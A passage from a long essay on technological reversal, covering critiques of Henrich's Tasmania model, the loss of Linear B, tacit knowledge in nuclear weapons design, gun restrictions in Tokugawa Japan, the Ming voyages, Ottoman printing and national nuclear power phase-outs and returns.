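The anthropologist Dwight Read criticised the model in 2006. He argued that learners could not realistically find and copy the most skilled person on the island, and that local groups were too isolated to form one pool. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, answered that assuming island-wide copying made his own conclusion harder to reach, because if people can copy only the best person nearby, the pool of people to learn from is smaller and skills are lost more easily. He also gave evidence of contact across the island. Hunting with dogs spread quickly after Europeans introduced the animals, and toolmakers used stone from a quarry 80 km away. Read (2012) concluded that data from both Tasmania and the Pacific islands did not support the model.

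Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, attacked both the model and the evidence. They showed that the effect of population size depends on whom people copy. It disappears if everyone copies a parent or follows the most common practice, and many studies of small societies have found that children learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had allowed for this in part. If only a share p of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, his equation becomes

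Δz̄ = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)].

The break-even population is the same for any p above zero, but skills change more slowly as p falls and do not change at all when p is zero. The two sides agree on this part of the mathematics but disagree about whether people in small societies learned enough from the best experts for the effect to matter.

Vaesen and colleagues also objected that people can respond to a decline in skill in ways the model omits. If a group loses its best net makers and catches 90 fish a day instead of 100, it may practise more, eat more of something else or accept the smaller catch rather than give up nets.

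The strongest evidence from Vaesen and colleagues concerns Tasmania itself. Citing Andersson and Read (2016), they counted bone points as the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, and Tasmanians later made more difficult things, including woven baskets and waterproof shelters. Vaesen and colleagues also described Tasmanian bark canoes as seaworthy, while Henrich called the islanders' boats crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along as they swam. Another archaeologist has suggested that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, but Henrich pointed out that seal bones continue in the later layers and fish bones do not.

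Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two found a link with population size and six did not. Several of the six found that tools were more complex in riskier environments, which suggests that need may matter more than population size.

Tasmanians did stop making bone tools, but Henrich's claim that they lost a whole set of useful technologies because there were too few of them is much less certain. Even if he was right, his model describes a few thousand people with no writing and no contact with outsiders. A technology with millions of users is unlikely to disappear this way, though the risk is greater if only a small group of specialists knows how to make or use it.

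### The loss of writing in Greece

Writing in Bronze Age Greece depended on small groups of palace scribes. At Pylos, Mycenae, Thebes and Knossos, they wrote an early form of Greek in a script of nearly 90 signs, now called Linear B, to record taxes, rations, livestock and stores on clay tablets. Scholars who compared the handwriting at Pylos attribute its tablets to a few dozen people. There is no sign that merchants wrote letters or that poets wrote down their verses.

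Fires and attacks destroyed most of the palaces around 1200 BC, and Linear B disappeared with them. The next Greek writing on the mainland dates from the eighth century BC and uses an alphabet that Greeks had adapted from the Phoenicians. People there apparently did without writing for about 400 years. Nobody could read Linear B again until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

Some Greeks may have kept writing on wood or skins that have since rotted. The surviving tablets lasted mainly because the fires that destroyed the palaces also baked the clay. But Greeks took nothing from Linear B when they later adopted the alphabet, which would be surprising if many people had still been using the old script. On Cyprus, where writing continued, Greek speakers kept using a local script for centuries after they had learned the alphabet.

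The scribes' skill was difficult to learn, and its loss resembles the process in Henrich's model, but lack of demand was probably the more important cause. Without palaces to collect taxes and issue rations, a scribe had no employer and no reason to train a successor. Writing would have had a much better chance of surviving the fall of the palaces if farmers and traders had also used it in their work.

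The Greek loss of writing comes close to a strict reversal, since use fell to almost nothing for centuries and no substitute did the same job. The loss was regional, because Egyptians, Assyrians and Phoenicians went on writing throughout. It does little to weaken the argument that competition makes useful technologies hard to give up, because no Greek state chose to abandon writing while its rivals kept it. The palace states that had used writing no longer existed. When Greeks had a use for it again, they could learn it from their neighbours.

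### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be "uninvented", because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. They argued that much of what a weapons designer knows is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work alongside someone experienced, rather than explicit knowledge, which they can write down in words, equations or drawings.

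The evidence came partly from interviews with American nuclear weapons designers. Designers use computer programs to predict how a weapon will behave, but the programs simplify the physics. Judging when a prediction is reliable takes experience, which the designers had gained by comparing predictions with the results of nuclear tests. The rest of the evidence was historical. At the Los Alamos laboratory, which opened in 1943, designing the first bombs took thousands of people more than two years. Before it opened, some physicists had expected the design to be fairly simple once they had the uranium or plutonium. Later programmes were also slow, although everyone then knew that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and others, but did not test a copy until 1949. Britain took from 1947 to 1952, even with scientists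 who had worked at Los Alamos.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped, and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important but limited sense. A government that wanted them back would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of just following old plans. They thought a ban on testing could cause some of this loss even if governments kept their weapons, because new designers would have no way to check their judgement.

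In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads from the 1970s and 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency no longer knew how to make the material. The agency had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who understood it had left. Engineers eventually made Fogbank again, but the difficulties delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

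The main argument against MacKenzie and Spinardi is that the first designers also lacked tacit knowledge of nuclear weapons, yet succeeded in little more than two years. Later designers would know that a bomb works and would have far better computers. The slow Soviet programme is also weak evidence about design skill, since finding uranium and producing plutonium took much of the time. The simplest design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, needs less expertise than a plutonium bomb. The United States used it over Hiroshima without first testing a complete weapon.

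An experiment in the 1960s bears on this disagreement. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists, who had doctorates but no experience with weapons, to design a bomb using only public information. By 1967 they had produced a design for a plutonium bomb that the laboratory considered credible. This shows that people without a designer's training can do much of the design work from published physics. However, the physicists did not have to build anything, and experienced staff at the laboratory told them how experiments would turn out when they asked.

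The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long it would take to rebuild the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that lost skills would make this impossible, and their critics can accept that a new team would need time to learn. If every country had dismantled its weapons and its designers had retired, a government might need years instead of months to rebuild them. Other governments would then have longer to notice and respond, provided they could also track the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A government that still had a stock of either would have much less to relearn, especially if it accepted the simple uranium design.

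## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan and other restrictions by a single government

Japan is the usual example of a country that deliberately gave up a powerful weapon. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese travellers brought matchlocks, guns fired by a burning cord, to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years, and when Japan invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up between a quarter and a third of its army. Perrin argued that after 1637 the Japanese turned from guns back to the sword for more than 200 years, until American warships arrived in 1853. In his account, the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, resented a weapon that let poor men kill their social superiors, and the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, cut off the supply.

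A text published by the Nippon Foundation quotes Perrin recommending Japan's experience as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. In 1979 Kirkus Reviews called it "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Jared Diamond repeated the story in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), and a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) asked students how Japan had done it and what others could learn. Karp (2017) still wrote that Japan had eradicated virtually all its firearms 400 years ago. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) points out that both sides of the American gun debate use the story. Supporters of gun control cite it as a success, while the gun-rights advocate David Kopel argues that it worked only because Japan was an isolated dictatorship.

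Perrin thought the episode proved that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". In an early review of his book, *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) could not see that it proved this at all. Watt did praise the way Perrin told the history, which has since become the most disputed part of the book.

### The guns that villagers kept

Historians in Japan have argued against Perrin since the 1980s. Enomoto, a researcher at Meiji University, collected their evidence, including gun counts from several domains (the territories that lords governed under the shogun).

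| Place | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto (some major parts) | 1,630 in 1634; 2,173 in 1641 | |
| Matsumoto | More than 1,000 in 1687 | The domain's warriors held 200 |
| Shiiba | 436 in 1745; 586 in 1836 | There were 955 households in 1745 |
| Mibu | 158 in 1863 | In 1633 the lord had to keep 80 ready for war |

In Matsumoto, villagers had at least five guns for every one the warriors had. In Kumamoto, villagers' holdings grew by a third between 1634 and 1641, although Perrin dated the turn away from guns to the middle of that period. In the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, an estimated 14,000 villagers fought their lords, with guns on both sides. Afterwards the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels. According to Enomoto, his successor, though appointed by the shogunate, gave them back in 1639.

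Some writers trace the restrictions back to the "sword hunt" of 1588, when the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand in their weapons, including guns. According to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), officials in Kaga province collected 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but the list includes no guns. Enomoto concludes that the order mainly concerned who could carry swords in public, because swords showed who was a warrior.

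Villagers wanted guns because boar and deer ate their crops. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) found that guns were surprisingly common in villages and that for much of the period people thought of them as farm tools. The lord nominally owned many of them, and the village decided who could be trusted with one. Enomoto describes a man whose village refused to let him use his gun for another year because the villagers considered him selfish.

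The government was much stricter about shooting people. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village whose inhabitants used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Villagers who protested against their lords sometimes brought guns but fired them only as signals, and the lords generally avoided shooting at the protesters. Historians describe this as an informal agreement. A lord who broke it risked losing his legitimacy among the people he governed.

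These counts cover only a few domains and include only the guns officials knew about. In the late 1830s, inspectors found hidden guns in 498 villages in the region around Edo, now Tokyo. The usual national estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns is based on the number of samurai, and Howell warned that the true figure could be far higher. Villagers kept many guns, but under a licensing system that allowed officials to confiscate registered ones. In what appears to be the same Matsumoto survey, officials inspected 1,040 guns and confiscated 500.

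### Peace, policy and the gunsmiths

Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1860s. Peter Lorge wrote that this peace had made Japan's gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman wrote that guns went out of style because war ended. Both historians are quoted by lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. Alexander Astroth sided with Perrin, arguing that the shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacture and innovation in the 17th century and that peace was not the reason.

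The shogunate tried to control the supply of guns. In 1607 it ordered gunsmiths to gather at Nagahama, in central Japan, and to clear every order with the government. It later paid them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, which gave them less reason to sell in secret. By 1673 the government's own orders had shrunk to 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, according to Perrin's figures as lupusyonderboy reports them.

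Those figures cover one customer at one centre. Smiths at Sakai, near Osaka, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s but 3,883 in 1653, according to Galindo García. That was 46 years after the restrictions began and 15 years after the last major battle, so neither peace nor the order of 1607 had ended the trade. Galindo García links the boom to demand from villagers, whom the authorities allowed to use guns for hunting and protecting crops.

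Gun production at Sakai then collapsed. Galindo García gives two figures for the years around 1700, about 500 guns a year and fewer than 50, and even the higher one is 87% below the 1653 level. Output fell most sharply around 1670 and 1700, after the shogunate had tightened the rules on ownership, first near Edo and then across the country. This timing supports Astroth's argument, since Japan had been at peace for decades before the first drop.

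But the shogunate's tight restrictions did not end gun manufacture, and some of the work only moved elsewhere. Local gunsmiths took over rural customers, because the smiths of Sakai and of Kunitomo, the gunmaking village at Nagahama, could not accept private orders until the 1730s and 1740s. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then set up his own gun works, which ran until the 19th century, according to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a guide from Japan's land and tourism ministry. Business also recovered for some makers in Sakai. Sakai City's *堺と国友* (2024), a notice for a public lecture, reports that researchers studying the papers of the Inoue family of gunsmiths found that new orders increased late in the Tokugawa period. The family's output grew while the city's older gunsmith houses declined, according to Hayashi's *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*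 (林, 2024).

Warriors also kept their guns, and gunnery became a respectable martial art. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual volley.

Perrin's case is stronger on gun design. Matchlocks remained the dominant firearm in Japan for more than three centuries while newer designs gradually replaced them in the West, according to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, which needs no burning cord, by 1643, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but it never spread. Smiths at Kunitomo made only modest progress in two centuries, making barrels lighter and beginning to use screws. The effects of peace and policy are hard to separate. Lords with no war to fight had little reason to pay for better guns, but the shogunate's control over weapons also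 helped keep the peace.

### The kind of reversal that remains

Gun ownership in Tokugawa Japan does not meet the test for a strict reversal, because there is no evidence that it fell by half. The use of guns in battle did fall to almost nothing for two centuries, and no better weapon replaced them. But swords and spears also went out of use in battle, because there were hardly any battles. The policy restricted one use of guns, since the authorities let people shoot animals but punished them for shooting each other. The other lasting change was that military guns stopped improving much, which is less relevant to whether a society can give up a technology it already has.

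Foreign pressure ended the stagnation. In the 1840s Takashima Shūhan, a samurai from Nagasaki, began importing Dutch muskets. Modern firearms spread more widely after the American squadron arrived in 1853, and Japanese armies used them in the civil war of 1863–68 (Romanchev 2024, *Guns for the Samurai*). In 1867 the shogunate ordered 40,000 of the latest French rifles. It had also been forced to let the domains rearm, and some of them soon overthrew it. Hayashi notes that modern rifles then replaced the matchlock so completely that nobody practises the craft of making it today, although smiths still forge swords.

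Japan did later take guns from most of its civilians, on the orders of the American-led occupation that followed its defeat in 1945. The Japanese government objected that the police already had civilian guns under control, but gave way. By the end of March 1946 it had confiscated 395,891 rifles and 384,212 hunting rifles, according to Enomoto. An ordinance that June banned civilians from owning firearms and swords, with licences for exceptions such as hunting, and later laws have kept the general ban for 80 years. This is also a restriction of a use, since soldiers and police still carry guns, but it is much better evidence that a government can disarm civilians than anything the shoguns did.

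### The Ming voyages and Ottoman printing

China's Ming dynasty voyages are often cited alongside Japan's restrictions on firearms. Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming court sent seven large fleets into the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He, some of which reached East Africa, and then it stopped sending them. Diamond used this as an example of the danger of political unity, because a single court could halt the fleets of a whole region, whereas Columbus could take his plan from one European ruler to the next until one paid for it.

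Many historians now describe a narrower change, in which the Ming court gave up one costly use of ocean-going ships but China did not give up ocean shipping. The fleets were expensive state missions, meant to display Chinese power and persuade foreign rulers to send tribute. Civil officials disliked the cost and the influence of the palace eunuchs who ran the voyages, and defense against the Mongols on the northern frontier was a more urgent expense. China's ban on private overseas trade was a separate policy. The dynasty's founder had introduced it by 1371, decades before the first voyage, and smugglers evaded it until the court relaxed it in 1567. Chinese merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia throughout, though shipbuilders may have lost the skill of making the largest ships.

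In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz found no good Ottoman evidence for two decrees against printing, and traced the claim that they existed to European writers. Sultan Bayezid II is said to have banned printing in the 1480s, and Selim I to have renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. These bans are the usual explanation for why Muslims in the empire had no press of their own until Ibrahim Müteferrika opened one in Istanbul in the 1720s. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the end of the 15th century, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. Even with the sultan's permission, Müteferrika's press produced only 17 titles in about 14 years. Readers were used to manuscripts and had plenty of copyists to supply them, so weak demand may have mattered as much as any official restriction.

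Printing in Arabic script had never spread among Ottoman Muslims, so there was nothing to reverse. This was a case of non-deployment if the sultans did ban it, and only slow adoption if they did not.

### Why Japan could hold back

Of the three cases, Japan best fits the idea that a single government can hold back a military technology until foreign rivals arrive. The shogunate had authority over every lord who might have gained from better guns. It made the lords leave their wives and heirs in Edo as hostages, and guards at 53 checkpoints on the main roads watched for guns bound for the city. A lord who accepted the limits could therefore expect them to apply to most of his neighbours too, although Sendai's secret gun works shows that lords did not fully trust each other to comply. From the late 1630s until the 19th century, no foreign power seriously threatened Japan, so it could fall behind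 in gun design without being conquered.

The Ming court did have an armed rival in the Mongols, but ocean-going fleets were of little use against cavalry, and the Mongol threat gave the court a reason to spend less on them. The court also did not revive the voyages when Portuguese ships reached the Chinese coast in the 1510s. The Ottomans fought strong neighbours for centuries and adopted cannon and muskets early, while their lack of printed books did not obviously hurt them in battle. Military competition seems to put the most pressure on governments to adopt or keep technologies that a rival could soon use to military advantage. It leaves them much freer to neglect technologies like printing, whose benefits are slower and harder to see.

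## Nuclear power phase-outs and returns

Italy, Germany and Taiwan gave up nuclear power through elections, laws and referendums, while neighbours and competitors kept it. Tokugawa Japan, by contrast, could neglect its guns because no foreign power was close enough to take advantage. Few reversals are as well documented as the nuclear ones, because operators publish the output of nearly every reactor. Nuclear power should be easier to give up than electricity or the computer, because other power stations can replace reactors, yet most countries that have run reactors still run them.

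### Record output and a smaller share

Nuclear power stations generated 2,702 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The association, which represents the industry, puts nuclear power's share of the world's electricity at 9%, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s.

Opponents of the industry use nearly the same numbers. Green (2026), who campaigns against nuclear power for Friends of the Earth Australia, summarises the latest World Nuclear Industry Status Report in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*. The report is an annual survey by analysts who are generally sceptical of the industry's prospects. They put output at 2,703 TWh and nuclear's share at 8.8%, about half the 1996 peak of 17.5%. The International Energy Agency's total is higher, at 2,850 TWh (The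 Deep Dive, *Global Nuclear Power Generation Hits All-Time High in 2025*, 2026), probably because it includes electricity that the stations use themselves.

Nuclear power's share of electricity halved because the world now uses much more electricity. To keep 17.5% of the total, nuclear stations would have had to generate about 5,300 TWh in 2025, almost twice what they did. The test for a strict reversal is based on use rather than share, and by that measure nuclear power has not declined.

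World output slipped after 2006, however, as western and central Europe generated less, then fell sharply in 2011 and 2012 after the Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan. Most of the recovery since then has been in Asia. Outside China, output in 2025 was still 14% below its 2006 level, according to Green. The 2025 edition of the status report counted 104 reactors started and 101 closed over two decades, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). China started 51 and closed none, so the rest of the world closed almost two reactors for every one it started.

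### From an accident to a closed reactor

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compiled a table of technologies that people declined to pursue despite large incentives. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* attributes the nuclear case to political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents that served as "warning shots".

Opposition to nuclear power often started with a dispute over one site. In 1964 a Californian utility gave up its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay after residents objected to building it beside the San Andreas fault. In 1975 farmers and winegrowers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, and the reactor was never built. The organisations that such campaigns left behind had members, experts and political contacts, so they could respond quickly when an accident made nuclear safety a national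 issue.

Germany closed its last reactors almost 50 years after the protests at Wyhl. The Green party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, joined the federal government in 1998, and a 2002 law limited how much electricity each reactor could still produce. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, then reversed course within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Eight of the country's 17 reactors closed for good that year, and parliament set closing dates for the other nine. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months later than planned because Russia had cut its gas deliveries to Europe.

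Italy moved much faster. It had opened four nuclear plants before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and it held a referendum in November 1987. The ballot questions covered details such as the state's power to overrule local councils on where to build plants, but politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power. The last two plants closed in 1990 (*Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power*, World Nuclear News, 2026). A later government was preparing to build reactors again when the Fukushima accident occurred. In June 2011, 94% of voters rejected new reactors.

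In Taiwan the dispute followed party lines. Kuomintang governments built the island's six reactors, while the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). After Fukushima, protesters pushed a Kuomintang government to seal an unfinished plant in 2014. The DPP took power in 2016 and passed a law to phase out nuclear power by 2025. Nuclear power's share of Taiwan's electricity fell from 19% in 2011 to zero, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026).

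In a November 2018 referendum, Taiwanese voters chose to abolish the country's nuclear phase-out law, but two months later the economics minister ruled out any extensions or restarts, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The reactors had 40-year licences, so the government could close them by letting the licences expire. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed in May 2025. A referendum that August on restarting the plant failed because fewer than the required 5 million people voted in favour, according to the Taiwanese climate group TCAN.

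Accidents alone do not explain these exits. France kept its reactors after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, and China soon resumed approving new ones. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* leaves open how far accidents change a technology's course and how far opponents just find them useful to cite. It also describes the public's reaction as hard to predict, since Chernobyl was a strong argument for better reactor design but many people took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power entirely.

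Organised opposition with political allies seems to have mattered at least as much, as did the availability of substitutes. Taiwan burned more fossil fuel, and in 2025 gas and coal supplied 83% of its electricity. Italy stopped producing nuclear power but, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026), became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries.

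### Whether opposition or cost stopped new building

Most countries never held a vote on nuclear power, and many of them simply ordered fewer reactors as costs rose. AI Impacts thinks opposition was behind much of this too. The argument depends on learning, the tendency of a technology to become cheaper as people make more of it. If the first unit costs C₁, the unit numbered x costs

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b),

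where b measures how fast people learn. Each doubling of the number built therefore multiplies the cost by the same fraction, 2^(−b).

In an invented example, the tenth reactor costs 100, and each doubling of the number of reactors built cuts the cost by 20%. After three doublings, the 80th reactor costs about 51. If new safety rules raise that cost by half, to 77, the industry has to build about 280 reactors in total before learning brings the cost back to 51. But utilities order fewer reactors at 77 than at 51, so the industry may never build that many.

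According to AI Impacts, reactors had been getting cheaper, as technologies usually do, until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to raise the cost of each plant and cut the number built. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn and to try new designs on a small scale. The group cites Peter Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), which argued that the disruption had deprived the world of large benefits.

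AI Impacts also estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build, and that blocking nuclear power has sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. Its table gives a lower financial range of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. The two financial estimates barely overlap, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

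Even if society lost that much, it is unclear who was tempted. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is cleaner air, which helps millions of people a little but earns a utility nothing. This is AI Impacts' main reason for doubting that the case shows strong resistance to temptation. The group also notes that people blame regulators for approving a plant that fails but give them little credit for one that works.

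Other people think nuclear power would have struggled even without protesters. American utilities were ordering far fewer reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast and interest rates were high. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that construction costs in France rose from one generation of reactors to the next, which is hard to attribute to a lack of orders because the state strongly supported nuclear power and built standard designs in series.

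Recent French projects have gone worse. The reactor at Flamanville took 18 years from the start of construction to grid connection, according to Infodujour's *Nucléaire : la France rattrapée par le climat, l'Ukraine par la guerre* (2026). The estimate for six further reactors has risen 41% since 2021, to €72.8 billion. But France had built very few reactors since the 1990s, so Flamanville is also consistent with the view that interrupted learning causes delays and high costs.

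Experience in Asia suggests that building reactors steadily can reduce costs and construction times. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that costs had fallen in South Korea, which kept building similar reactors. A Chinese reactor connected in 2025 took 62 months to build, and an Indian one took 163. The World Nuclear Association considers the Chinese time consistent with the benefits of building standard designs in series, although China's government also makes land, loans and permits easier to get.

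Opposition and regulation probably explain part of the rise in costs, but AI Impacts' tenfold figure seems too large to attribute to safety rules alone. Wages, interest during long delays and poor management also made American plants more expensive. How much of the increase came from opposition and regulation affects whether the decline counts mostly as replacement by cheaper gas and coal or partly as a political withdrawal.

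### How many countries closed every reactor

At the start of 2026, 31 countries operated commercial reactors and five others had closed all of theirs, according to status report data in The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, also by Green. The number of countries operating reactors was still 31 on 1 July 2026. So five of the 36 countries that had ever run commercial reactors, or 14%, had given them up.

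| Place | Last reactor closed | Main reason | Later steps towards a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1990 | Referendum after Chernobyl | Parliament passed an enabling law in September 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | 1999 | Its only reactor was old and costly to keep running | Voters backed a new plant in 2024 |
| Lithuania | 2009 | The European Union made closure a condition of membership | Voters rejected a planned new plant in 2012 |
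| Germany | 2023 | Law passed after Fukushima | The coalition that took office in 2025 did not plan to reopen any |
| Taiwan | 2025 | Phase-out policy after Fukushima | Voters backed a return in November 2026 |

The rate depends on how reversal is defined. If temporary shutdowns count, seven of the 36 countries (19%) have gone without nuclear power at some point after adopting it. The seven include Armenia and Japan, which are among the 31 countries still operating reactors. Armenia closed both its reactors in 1989, after an earthquake, and restarted one in 1995 after years of severe power shortages. Japan had no reactor running for almost two years from September 2013. Only three of the 36 countries (8%) closed every reactor mainly because of domestic politics. The count excludes Austria as a case of non-deployment, because it finished a reactor but its voters narrowly decided in 1978 not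 to switch it on.

The rate is also uncertain because the cases are linked. Italy's exit followed Chernobyl, and Germany and Taiwan responded to Fukushima. The count might well be lower if either accident had not happened. The count could still rise, since most of the 31 countries have ageing reactors and may not replace them.

A strict reversal requires that a country closed its last reactor at least 25 years ago, and only Italy and Kazakhstan did. Kazakhstan had one reactor and plenty of coal, so its closure looks more like retiring old equipment. Italy is the better candidate. Its Caorso plant had been in commercial operation for less than ten years when it officially closed, and with construction already paid for, running it would probably have been cheaper than generating the same electricity from imported fuel. New reactors, however, might have cost Italy more to build than gas-fired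 power plants. Italy therefore comes close to a strict reversal, but only of domestic production.

Three of the five places that closed all their nuclear reactors have since taken a formal step towards returning to nuclear power, through a law or a vote. None of the three was generating it again by December 2026.

### Attempts to return

In Taiwan, the opposition parties put the question to voters again on 28 November 2026. According to preliminary results reported by World Nuclear News, about 7.4 million people voted to abolish the nuclear-free policy and 4.6 million voted against (62% to 38%). The result does not repeal the remaining legal provisions for the phase-out or permit any plant to restart. The cabinet said it would continue to expand renewable energy.

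The DPP government had already begun to change its policy. In March 2026 the state utility, Taipower, submitted a plan to restart Maanshan, and the regulator approved it on 24 September, according to UA.News' *Taiwan regulator approves Maanshan nuclear plant restart plan*. Taipower must now inspect the equipment and test the plant's earthquake resistance, and the regulator will then review the results. The economics minister said the plant could restart in 2028 at the earliest, though an alliance of environmental groups expected the inspections and tests to take two to five years.

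Fear of China was one reason for the change. Focus Taiwan reported that a lawmaker cited an American war game in which a Chinese blockade would exhaust Taiwan's gas in ten days and its coal in seven weeks. By contrast, a reactor can run for well over a year between refuellings. This fits the argument that competition between states makes it harder to do without a useful technology. But Taiwan closed its reactors despite facing the same threat throughout the phase-out. The threat seems to have become a stronger argument for nuclear power once the island depended almost entirely on imported fuel.

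Taipower ruled out restarting Jinshan, Taiwan's oldest nuclear plant, because its reactors had closed in 2018 and 2019 and the equipment had aged badly. As closed plants age, phase-outs become harder to reverse, even when the politics change.

Belgium's parliament dropped the country's 2003 phase-out policy in May 2025, when several reactors had already closed or were close to their closing dates. Three reactors closed that year, two of them after the vote. By April 2026 five of the country's seven reactors had closed, according to *Belgien stoppt Rückbau aller Atomkraftanlagen* (2026), an article in the right-wing German weekly Junge Freiheit. On 30 April 2026 the government announced talks to buy all seven from the French company Engie and halted dismantling. Workers had been due to remove key control equipment within weeks from Tihange 1, which officials saw as one of the best candidates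 for a restart, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors*.

The talks have gone slowly. The two sides first aimed for a broad agreement by 1 October, but by late that month the deadline had moved to 4 November. Prime Minister Bart De Wever had prepared draft laws to force a sale if the talks failed, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The two sides then moved the deadline to 12 December, World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reported. Engie and the government had also been arguing about the cost of decommissioning the plants, which some projections put almost €3 billion above the €8.7 billion already set aside.

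Italy has no plant to restart. On 23 September 2026 its Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that lets the government write rules for nuclear power within 12 months but does not authorise any reactor. The government wants small modular reactors, whose parts would be made in factories, but no one has shown that they work commercially in Europe. A 300-megawatt unit would cost €3 billion to €6 billion, according to industry estimates reported by ABC News. Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants.

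Italian opinion seems to have changed. In a June 2026 poll, about 55% supported new kinds of reactor, whereas a third had favoured reconsidering nuclear power five years earlier. The questions differed, so the wording may explain part of the increase. Support was strongest among younger people, who do not remember Chernobyl.

In 2017, 58% of Swiss voters approved a phase-out policy that banned new reactors but let existing ones run while they were safe, and four reactors still produce about 30% of the country's electricity, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants*. In June 2026, parliament voted to lift the ban. Opponents then submitted more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, as Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) reported in October. Swiss law requires 50,000. Sweden and South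 Korea also adopted phase-out policies and dropped them before closing all their reactors.

Japan has gone furthest in bringing reactors back, but its nuclear output is still less than half of what it was in 2010. It had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. Operators restarted the first in August 2015 and had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. In mid-2026 another 18 were still in long-term outage, according to Green, and operators have permanently closed most of the rest. If output stays below half its 2010 level until about 2037, Japan will have met the size and time conditions for a strict reversal, although its governments have spent most of the period so far trying to restart reactors.

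Electricity demand from data centres has become an argument for returning to nuclear power. Taiwan's opposition parties said the island needed it for its semiconductor and AI industries. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, mentioned data centres and AI when the nuclear law passed, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Nucleare sostenibile, via libera del Senato alla delega al governo*. But neither country has built or restarted a reactor to meet this demand. Michele Governatori of the Italian think tank ECCO expects Italy's new law to show how little private investors want to pay for one.

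A more concrete example comes from the United States, where Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner had closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money, but could plan a restart because the reactor was still standing and a customer was willing to pay. Italy has neither a usable plant nor a committed buyer, and most of Germany's reactors are already being taken apart.

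## Banned weapons

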